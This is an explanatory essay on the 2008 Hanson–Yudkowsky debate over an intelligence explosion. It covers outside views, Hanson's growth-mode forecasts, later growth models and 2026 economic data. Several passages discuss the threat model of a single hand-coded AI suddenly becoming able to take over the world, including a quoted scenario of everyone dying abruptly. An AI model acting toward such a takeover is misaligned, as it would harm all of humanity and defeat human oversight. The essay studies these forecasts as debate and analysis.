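# Rival Outside Views in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky Debate on the Intelligence Explosion

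## The 2008 debate and the idea of an outside view

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate took place mostly in blog posts in late 2008. It was about what would happen once people built a machine that could think as well as they do, and in particular whether one such machine could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought this very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, took the possibility seriously enough to make it his life's work. Nobody had built such a machine, so both men reasoned from past events. Hanson looked to farming and the industrial revolution, and Yudkowsky to the origin of life and the rise of human beings. Much of the debate was about which of these events were the right ones to reason from.

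### The two men and their blog

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to a biographical note in Reason magazine. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main subject was "Friendly AI", meaning a machine whose final goals are benevolent, however powerful it becomes.

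Both wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about the systematic mistakes people make in forming beliefs. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (November 2006) announces the blog's launch, lists both men and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its founding group, and describes it as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry, it remained a group blog until 2009, when the discussion site LessWrong opened, and then became Hanson's own. The setting added some tension to the argument, because the two kept disagreeing in front of their own readers even though both held that honest reasoners who know each other's opinions should not.

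### How the debate ran

The first exchange came in June 2008, when Hanson published "Economics of the Singularity" in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and followed it on 20 June with a blog post, "Outside View of the Singularity". "Singularity" then commonly meant the arrival of machines smarter than people, though Hanson used it for any sudden jump in the growth rate. Yudkowsky responded on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which he called a down payment on his views, and Hanson replied in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism".

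The main series began on 12 November 2008, when Hanson asked his readers what would make them invest in an imaginary company whose tools kept improving one another. Within a week the two were arguing about method. On 18 November Yudkowsky posted "The Weak Inside View" and Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", a summary of where he thought they stood. Hanson then described the scenario he thought most likely in "Emulations Go Foom", which LessWrong's rerun dates to 22 November. ("Foom" is the debate's slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. The series wound down in mid-December. GreaterWrong, which mirrors LessWrong's archive, dates Yudkowsky's "Not Taking Over the World" to 15 December.

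Most readers now find these posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which MIRI published in 2013. Its first three parts hold 55 posts, including the guest posts and two from June 2008. The rest includes a transcript of an in-person debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how an AI's growth might unfold.

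The book is a convenient but imperfect record. It dates Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" 10 November, which cannot be right, because Hanson opens the post by quoting "Setting the Stage" and complaining that it had drawn no response. The post went up on 19 November. The editors also changed some of the vocabulary. LessWrong's page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists Yudkowsky's June essay under its original title, "Optimization and the Singularity", but the book calls it "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". So where the phrase "intelligence explosion" appears in one of the book's 2008 posts, it may not have appeared on the blog. The debate continued after the book, with a further post by Hanson in 2014 and another exchange in 2017 about the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

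### The intelligence explosion, and two questions about it

Yudkowsky credited the central idea to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a machine better than any that people could design. Its successor could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

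Good's argument alone doesn't establish how fast the loop of improvement would run. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, each step may take longer than the last, even though the machines are getting smarter. The steps would speed up if the added intelligence more than made up for the added difficulty. Hanson and Yudkowsky both looked for precedents to judge which to expect.

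Hanson and Yudkowsky also expected thinking machines to be built in different ways. Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a program that people write by hand, while Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come first. An emulation, or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain in fine detail and modeling its cells on a computer. Hanson estimated from trends in the relevant technologies that emulations were about two to six decades away, whereas veteran AI researchers mostly told him that success by hand-coding was many decades off.

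"Foom" tends to conflate how fast the change would be with how local it would be, meaning whether a single AI or project would pull far ahead of everyone else or the gains would spread across the economy as they arrived. The two are better kept apart. A whole economy could speed up abruptly while thousands of firms traded the new machines and none of them got very far ahead. One firm could also build a commanding lead over many years without anything that deserved to be called an explosion.

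Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed, but both expected something startling. Hanson expected the next great transition to take a few years at most and to leave behind an economy that doubled in weeks rather than years. In "AI Go Foom", he summarized Yudkowsky as expecting an even faster change, in which a single computer would go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world in a few days. When asked whether this summary was acceptable, Yudkowsky restated his thesis in quite different terms and gave no such timetable.

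They disagreed more sharply about whether a takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky supplied the label when he objected to the title of Hanson's post "Friendliness Factors", which discussed what allows one competitor to outstrip the others. He said that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been clearer. Speed and locality are related, since a six-month head start means little in an economy that doubles every fifteen years and a great deal in one that doubles every month. But a fast takeoff does not have to be local, and evidence that a takeoff would be fast is not automatically evidence that it would be local.

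### What they agreed on, and the odds

Hanson's "Setting the Stage" comes closest to an agreed statement of the issue. It lists seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree, and these are more numerous and substantial than the heated later posts would suggest. Both seemed to think that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it was already worth thinking about. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Hand-coding and emulation were both feasible ways to build it, and some people should be working on how to make it "friendly". Many people said silly things about the subject, but it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.

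The other two points concern method, and both are concessions, because Hanson was about to rest his case on long-term historical trends. He granted that mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with "trend fitting and crude analogies", and that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so". The open question was therefore how much weight historical patterns deserve, and against what kind of rival argument, since nobody in the debate was claiming that history simply repeats itself.

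Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly about whether emulation or hand-coding would succeed first. Their largest disagreement, Hanson wrote, was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from "nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put this chance at less than 1% and said that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

The second figure is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's opinion. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky did not dispute it and corrected only the credit for the idea, which he thought belonged to Good. The forecast event excludes a takeoff led by emulations or shared by many hand-coded systems, so Hanson could give it a 1% chance and still expect enormous upheaval. Yudkowsky could be well above 10% and still think the event would probably not happen. Hanson also gave no period for the forecast and did not say whether it assumed that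 somebody builds a hand-coded AI at all. Still, a tenfold gap on a question this important is wide for two people who agreed on so much else.

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they trusted different tools. He said he relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which many researchers had tried out on many cases, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely worked out himself and few others had yet adopted. This account favors Hanson's side, but it raises an older question about when a forecaster should trust an analysis of the case at hand and when to trust the record of other cases.

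### Inside views and outside views

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from psychology, and their standard early statement is Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the case in hand, such as the plan, the steps, and the obstacles that come to mind. An outside view sets most of those details aside and starts from the statistics of past cases judged similar to the present one. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and therefore neglect the statistics of the past, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they anchor on plans and scenarios.

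Their best-known illustration comes from Daniel Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the group's expert on curriculum development how other teams had fared from a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also couldn't think of anything that made this team better than the others. The team carried on and finished about eight years later. The expert had known these facts all along, but nobody had used them to make a forecast until Kahneman asked about them.

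In a later retelling, excerpted in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls those other teams the "reference class". A reference class is the set of past cases that supply the statistics for an outside view.

One anecdote is weak evidence, but experiments support it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied people's tendency to believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. For their first study, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit the thesis, then predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could and the date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

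On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their own best estimate. Even their worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met those. The averages slightly understate the delays because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. The students' inside views ranked the projects rather well, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, but underestimated how long the projects would take.

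In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some participants to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, and the optimistic bias disappeared in that group. In another study, observers who predicted when other people would finish made more use of past experience but overestimated the times, which suggests that an outside view can remove the optimistic bias and still give an inaccurate prediction.

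Hanson had considered how the outside view applies to technology by 2005, when he asked in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to the Extropy mailing list, whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. *Beware the Inside View* gives an everyday example. While working on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle, Hanson several times felt sure that he had ruled out every possible place for a piece, which suggested that many pieces were missing or that some came from another puzzle. He overruled the feeling because so many faulty pieces seemed unlikely. When he finished, exactly one piece was missing and none were extra.

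Yudkowsky accepted all this for ordinary projects. His essay *Planning Fallacy* advises anyone doing something broadly similar to past projects to ask how long those took and to ignore whatever seems special about the new one. He warns that the answer will sound hideously long, then adds, "This answer is true. Deal with it." He objected to applying the method across processes that work in quite different ways, a complaint he had already made in dialogue form in *The Outside View's Domain*. So neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was for or against outside views in general.

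It can be hard to decide which past cases are similar. Buehler and colleagues list this among the reasons people fail to learn from experience, because past cases can look so unlike one another. A thesis student can easily find similar cases in earlier essays and other people's theses, but there are no such obvious comparisons for the first machine able to redesign itself.

Hanson compared the intelligence explosion to earlier sudden rises in the rate of growth, of which he thought there had been "perhaps four". Yudkowsky compared it to changes in how good designs come about, first through natural selection and then through human thought. He spoke of two earlier times when something had taken over the world, and he deliberately left out farming and industry.

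| Event | Rough date | Among Hanson's growth jumps | Among Yudkowsky's "takeovers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replicator (a chemical pattern that copies itself) | About 4 billion years ago or earlier | No | Yes |
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | Yes | No |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | Yes | Yes |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | Yes | No |
| Industry | 200 years ago | Yes | No |

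## Hanson's series of growth modes and the forecast he drew from it

Hanson's list of growth jumps came from work he had started ten years before the debate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) described two million years of economic history as a few long periods, or "growth modes", each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. The jumps from one mode to the next were of similar size. Assuming the next jump would be similar too, Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles every couple of weeks. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from the paper's revised version of May 2000.

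### Two million years of world product

Hanson modeled world product, the market value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody measured it before the last century or two, so economic historians have to infer it. DeLong (1998) found that population growth had closely tracked income per head before the Second World War, and used that relationship to infer output before 1820 from population estimates. Hanson kept most of this series but replaced its oldest figures, which traced back to a single 1960 article, with newer estimates that drew on genetic evidence. These put the population at about 10,000 around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

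An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, but early doublings of world product took hundreds of thousands of years and recent ones have taken a couple of decades at most. Hanson therefore tried modeling world product as a sum of several exponentials. The fastest-growing term in such a sum is negligible at first, but it eventually outgrows the rest and determines how fast the total grows. A sum of four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. Three of the terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution had been more gradual than a plain sum allows.

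He dealt with this by combining the modes through a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here *x* is the output of the older mode, *y* is the output of the newer one, and *a* sets how abruptly one replaces the other. If *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A higher value makes the switch sharper, as one would expect if the two modes compete for the same land and workers. A value near zero makes it very gradual, as when the modes complement each other. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Three modes were now enough, and the average error fell slightly to 1.7%. Hanson preferred this version.

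| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speedup over the mode before | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145-fold | more than 9.2 doublings by 2000 |

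The brain row measures growth in the size of the largest brain, not in world product. Fossils suggest that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson included the figure because an economy of humanlike creatures could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

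The industry row's doubling time of 6.3 years is shorter than the 15 years Hanson estimated for the economy of 2000 because, in the CES version, the industrial revolution was still under way. The economy was partway through a slow change to the new mode, which would not contribute more than the old one until 2020. Hanson looked for things that had been growing at roughly the new rate all along and found scientific journals. Their number had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that networks of specialists sharing knowledge were at the core of the industrial mode.

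Many parts of an economy grow faster than the whole for a while, but nearly all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. On Hanson's account, a new growth mode begins with a rare exception, a sector that keeps growing just as fast even after it has become most of the economy. He suggested that a mode might be impossible until the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why the economy had not grown faster earlier, and would make the amount of growth so far a rough guide to when the next mode is due.

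### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson's forecast depends on how much faster the next mode will grow and how long the present one will last. He estimated both from past values, assuming that the next transition would come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

The doubling time fell by a similar factor at each transition. It went from 34 million years to 224,000 years (a factor of about 152), then to 909 years (about 246), and then to 6.3 years (about 144). Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

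The samples for timing agree much less well. World product grew by 8.9 doublings under hunting and 7.6 under farming, a factor of a few hundred in each case. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, respectively. Only the comparison with brains, which doubled about 16 times, gave a future date, 2072. Hanson also tried counting the doublings of each mode's own term while that term dominated. Starting from 2020 at 6.3 years per doubling, this gave 2067 and 2075 by comparison with the two human modes and 2120 by comparison with brains. "Within the next century" is a fair summary of these dates, excluding the two that had already passed.

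Hanson illustrated such a transition by supposing that it was as gradual as the industrial revolution and first became noticeable in 2041. In that year growth would be 6% above its previous rate, so a 4% growth rate would become about 4.2%. The year before, the difference would have been under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040.

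Hanson gave a simpler version of the argument in *Economics Of The Singularity*, the June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article that started his exchange with Yudkowsky. He wrote that the farming economy doubled every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15, a 60-fold speedup, and that farming had grown some 250 times as fast as hunting. If the next jump fell in the same range, the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". It would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and might grow a million-fold within two more years. He counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so the next transition seemed overdue. The 16 doublings of the brain era again gave a later date, about 2075.

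The article's conclusion doesn't quite follow from its numbers. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. The article's range of a week to a month fits better with the paper's 6.3-year doubling time, which gives nine days to about five and a half weeks. The date of 2075 doesn't quite follow either, because six more doublings at 15 years each would run to the end of the century. The article seems to combine the simple figures of the four-term sum with conclusions from the CES version, whose 6.3-year mode it never mentions.

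### How far the answer moves

The precision of the CES estimate depends on treating the industrial revolution as a single jump that was still unfinished in 2000. The plain sum of exponentials fits the data almost as well, but it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, the first about 15-fold and the second about 4-fold. If the next jump is like the second, the economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every four years, which is a very large change but still much slower growth than doubling every two weeks.

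| Starting doubling time | Size of the next jump | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES version) | 144- to 246-fold | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (magazine article) | 60- to 250-fold | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| 15 years (four-term sum) | 4- to 270-fold | about 3 weeks to 4 years |
| 22 years (world growth of 3.2% a year) | 144- to 246-fold | about 5 to 8 weeks |

The date is just as sensitive. The four-term sum gave sample dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, which span about two centuries.

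Hanson's published forecasts all pointed to a large speedup, but the doubling times changed as he worked, ranging from days to years. In his first announcement, a June 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a faster mode within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published the same month, Hanson (1998) used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, and reached a fast-growth mode in roughly another century and a half. The May 2000 paper gave a doubling time of weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode whose doubling time would be "measured in days, not years".

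Hanson also tested both versions by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting how much the economy would grow by 2000. It grew 37-fold. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold, while the CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. The CES version's estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but its mid-transition date moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. The test has limited bearing on the main forecast, because the industrial mode was already under way in 1900. A closer test would try to predict the industrial revolution from data up to about 1600, which would include only two earlier jumps.

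### A forecast that names no invention

Hanson derived the forecast by dividing doubling times and counting doublings, which he could have done without knowing what farming or industry consisted of. The forecast therefore does not depend on anyone building an AI. His hedges concern the series itself: a faster mode must be physically possible, and the pattern must hold.

Hanson made a separate argument for machine intelligence in the IEEE Spectrum article. An innovation that improves one small sector can't speed up the whole economy much. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output. Human labor was the exception, since wages made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Hanson therefore looked for something that could replace labor throughout the economy, and thought brain emulations were the most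 likely candidate within a century.

Hanson gave three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth. People could make new machine workers far faster than they can raise and educate children, which alone might double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing had long been falling faster than the economy grew, and a workforce of computers would get cheaper at that rate. A growing economy would also use more computers, which would lead to more improvements in them. These reasons make a large speedup plausible, but they don't single out a doubling time of two weeks. In the 2000 paper, Hanson cited his own formal model, in which machine intelligence brought the doubling time down to a year or so, "or even much less", and noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years. Most of the extra speed in the two-week forecast therefore comes from the historical pattern.

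Either argument can fail without the other. Growth could speed up because of something nobody in 2008 had thought of, or machines could replace most labor and produce a jump much smaller than the earlier ones. Neither result would show whether a takeoff would be local. Hanson relied on a further argument for that, about how much the pioneers of each mode had gained over everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating surface features of history without accounting for their causes. In *The Weak Inside View*, he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the next growth mode turned out to be too fast, too slow, or not exponential at all. Hanson replied that he gave a probability of about 1/4 to 1/2 to the series "not continuing roughly as it has", so he would feel only one or two bits of surprise. (One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads, and two bits is the surprise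 of seeing it land heads twice in a row.)

Those odds are more modest than the article's opening, in which Hanson says he expects an upheaval "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson complained on his blog that this was a bit too bold. In the last draft he sent the magazine, he had written that such a discontinuity "may" follow and would be "just as dramatic" as the earlier two.

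### How much the past can support

Hanson's speed estimate rests on three jumps, one of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. Whether brains belong in the series matters more than how their growth is measured. Using relative brain size alone would raise the first jump from 150-fold to about 220-fold, but the forecast would still be a week or two. The magazine article also included a possible earlier era, defined by the growth of the universe, and called the identification of both that era and the brain era "very speculative". Without those eras, only two jumps remain. Their similar sizes are suggestive, but two numbers are too few to show how much such jumps tend to vary.

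The prehistoric data are also very thin. The claim of steady growth in the hunting era rests on the two genetic estimates and a population of about four million at the era's end, and many different histories could have produced three points close to a smooth curve. The anthropologists whose reading of the genetic evidence Hanson relied on wrote only that they could not reject exponential growth, which is weaker than saying that growth was exponential. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". His model implied that growth should have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to around 5,000 years ago, without the separate revolution in human behavior that many had proposed for 50,000 years ago.

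Hanson thought recent archaeology supported his view. Researchers had found stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artifacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago. But one would also expect a gradual build-up to farming if growth had been speeding up all along, without separate modes.

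### One accelerating curve

Several researchers have proposed this. The idea goes back to a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fit a single accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population. Projected forward, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a day they seem to have chosen as a joke. That date has now passed. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

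Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave such a curve an economic explanation. Let output be $Y = A p^{\alpha}$, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population, and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per head is then $A p^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as people crowd onto the land. Kremer assumed, following Malthus, that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence. Population can therefore grow only as fast as technology allows, at 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of *A*. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance *g* of a useful invention, which everyone else can then copy, so that technology grows at the rate *gp*. Putting the two together:

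$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The left side is the growth rate of population, so the larger the population, the faster it grows in percentage terms. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Kremer's table fits the equation fairly well until recently. Between 10,000 BC and 1950, population rose about 630-fold, from 4 million to 2.5 billion, and its growth rate rose about 400-fold, from 0.0045% to 1.8% a year. The growth rate then leveled off while population kept rising. Kremer attributed the leveling off to people having fewer children as they grow richer.

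Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a more general equation to world product since 10,000 BC, in which the growth rate is proportional to $y^B$, where *y* is world product. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and accelerates if *B* is positive. Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Doubling times that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to the model, hoping to make the explosion avoidable, but the estimated chance of avoiding it was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, and the median explosion date was 2047. Roodman, who did not believe in infinite output, took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries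 of steady growth suggest, and that it could rise sharply or collapse.

Hanson had tried a simple hyperbola himself. His best fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for either version of his growth-mode model. But those versions each had eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three, so a closer fit was to be expected.

Roodman's own checks of his model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) give some support to both pictures. He fit the model to the data up to a given date and compared its predictions with what came next. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break, as Hanson supposed. The four figures since 1990 were all low, because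 recent growth has been slower and steadier than a continually accelerating curve implies. One would expect a long stretch of steady growth after a jump within one of Hanson's modes.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that the early data could support any such curve. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepted that growth had sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no sign that this continued an older trend, and thought a one-off transition explained the evidence at least as well. His criticism also bears on Hanson's series, which uses largely the same population estimates after 10,000 BC. A one-off transition would look like one of Hanson's jumps, but it would give no reason to expect another.

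The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath Garfinkel's post that when data are poor, people should fall back on the simpler hypothesis, which he took to be continuous but noisy acceleration. He argued that a series of three exponentials needs more parameters and fits the relatively good data since 1500 "terribly". He also thought that people took the three-exponential picture seriously only because of a folk sense that farming and industry were discrete revolutions. Garfinkel's point about the data seems strong, and it weakens every precise forecast in this literature. It does not cast doubt on the speedup of the last few centuries, so the record still shows that growth rates can change a great deal.

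Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve are also more alike as forecasts than the argument over their shape suggests. Roodman pointed out that the modes would reach infinity too if one repeated Hanson's extrapolation through successive revolutions. The practical difference is that on a single curve the economy should already be speeding up from decade to decade, whereas Hanson's next mode could follow a long period of unremarkable growth.

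### World growth and growth models in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for world growth show nothing like a new growth mode. The International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expected 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The OECD's December outlook projected 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). At 3.2% a year, the world economy doubles in about 22 years.

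By these numbers, Hanson's preferred version, which put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, has been a modest failure. At the midpoint, the CES formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of the old and new modes' rates, which is a little under 6% a year, or a doubling about every 12.5 years. Actual growth has been not much more than half that rate. The simpler version, with its 15-year doubling time, implies 4.7% a year, which has also been too high. Roodman's curve has done worse, since it reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

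AI is already affecting these figures, mainly through investment. The OECD said the boom in AI spending had helped the world economy withstand an energy shock. It estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if more people used it more intensively. Less than 10% of individuals used it intensively at work every day, and most firms that had adopted it had not yet reorganized around it. Even if output growth rose by the full 0.6 points, the economy would take about 19 years to double.

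Some recent work questions whether growth within a mode is exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't attribute to the amount of labor and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts and not by constant percentages, so its growth rate tends to fall over time. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the yearly additions became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This fits Hanson's picture of rare breaks, but productivity grows roughly linearly between them instead of exponentially. Total output also depends on population and capital, so these findings do not directly refute his modes.

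*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published scenarios for AI's effect on economic growth. In the lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12% a year to output. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30%, output would double about every 2.6 years, still far slower than in Hanson's forecast, though Aschenbrenner also mentions the possibility of several doublings a year.

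The theoretical papers mostly work out the conditions that runaway growth would require. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes unbounded in finite time if data accumulation, which drives automation, and capital accumulation reinforce each other, while either alone gives only finite growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists what could hold the process back, including shortages of human labor, computing power and data.

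Other papers focus on research into AI itself. A central quantity is the return to research, the number of times the effective supply of automated researchers doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that progress slows down if this number is below one, because each advance then adds too little research labor to supply the greater effort the next one requires. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data, with substantial uncertainty. If returns stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. According to the same paper, gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching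 it.

These results concern the pace of AI progress, which could rise tenfold without the world economy doing the same. Unlike Hanson's forecast, each starts from a mechanism and describes what follows if machines can do certain work, so in the terms of the 2008 debate they are closer to inside views. They can make a new growth mode more believable, but they don't add another case to his short series of past jumps.

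Ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against a jump later in the century. In Hanson's illustration, the change is almost invisible in the growth rate a year before it becomes noticeable, and six years later it has transformed the economy. Growth figures would give even less warning of the outcome Yudkowsky fears. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes him as mainly expecting growth to hold at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

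## Farming and industry: what caused the speedups and who gained

Hanson tried to judge whether one group could capture most of the gains from the next transition by looking at how the pioneers of earlier growth modes had fared. He relied mostly on farming and industry, the two transitions with the best evidence. Yudkowsky doubted that either could reveal much about machines that redesign themselves.

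### Hanson's three reasons

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson granted that early adopters of a new growth mode gain an advantage, but he thought the advantage had shrunk with each transition. He suggested three possible explanations.

The first has to do with generations. A group with a better way of life can outbreed its neighbors, but only as fast as people have children. Hanson supposed that pioneers keep their lead for some fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time before others find something similar. By his growth estimates, with 25-year generations, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one. The pioneers of industry therefore had very little time to outbreed their neighbors before others caught up.

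His second explanation was that people had become better at sharing information. A new insight can spread by copying if neighbors can learn from each other; otherwise it spreads only when its holders multiply and replace everyone else. Hanson came to put most weight on this explanation. In "Friendliness Factors" he wrote that success had varied much less among competitors in farming and industry than at the origin of life, mainly because of "info becoming much leakier".

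The third was interdependence. Competitors who need each other's goods can't easily displace each other. Hanson's example was Britain, which started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. He took this to mean that the real unit of the revolution was Western Europe rather than Britain. As the world became interdependent on larger scales, smaller groups would find it harder to displace others.

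Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He considered the second and third trends fairly robust but warned that the first was sensitive to changes in generation times. This caveat is important because machine workers would greatly change generation times. If copying a worker took a day and the economy doubled every two weeks, each doubling would contain 14 generations, over 20 times as many as under industry. The reasoning behind the first trend would then imply more inequality than industry produced.

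Three transitions are also a small sample. If the size of the pioneers' gains had no trend, the gains would still be in descending order by chance one time in six.

Hanson's other remarks about the same events sound less reassuring. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that "a few" of about 4 million humans began to farm and that their communities grew very fast. In a November post about emulations, he wrote that the groups that first took up farming and industry "won so big that others were eventually converted or displaced". Being converted is very different from being displaced, and his argument about inequality depends on how often each happened.

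### What caused farming and industry

Who could have captured the gains from the two speedups depends partly on what caused them. If a single clever idea had set off farming or industry, its inventors might have kept it to themselves, but no small group could have made the jump alone if a whole economy first had to reach a certain size.

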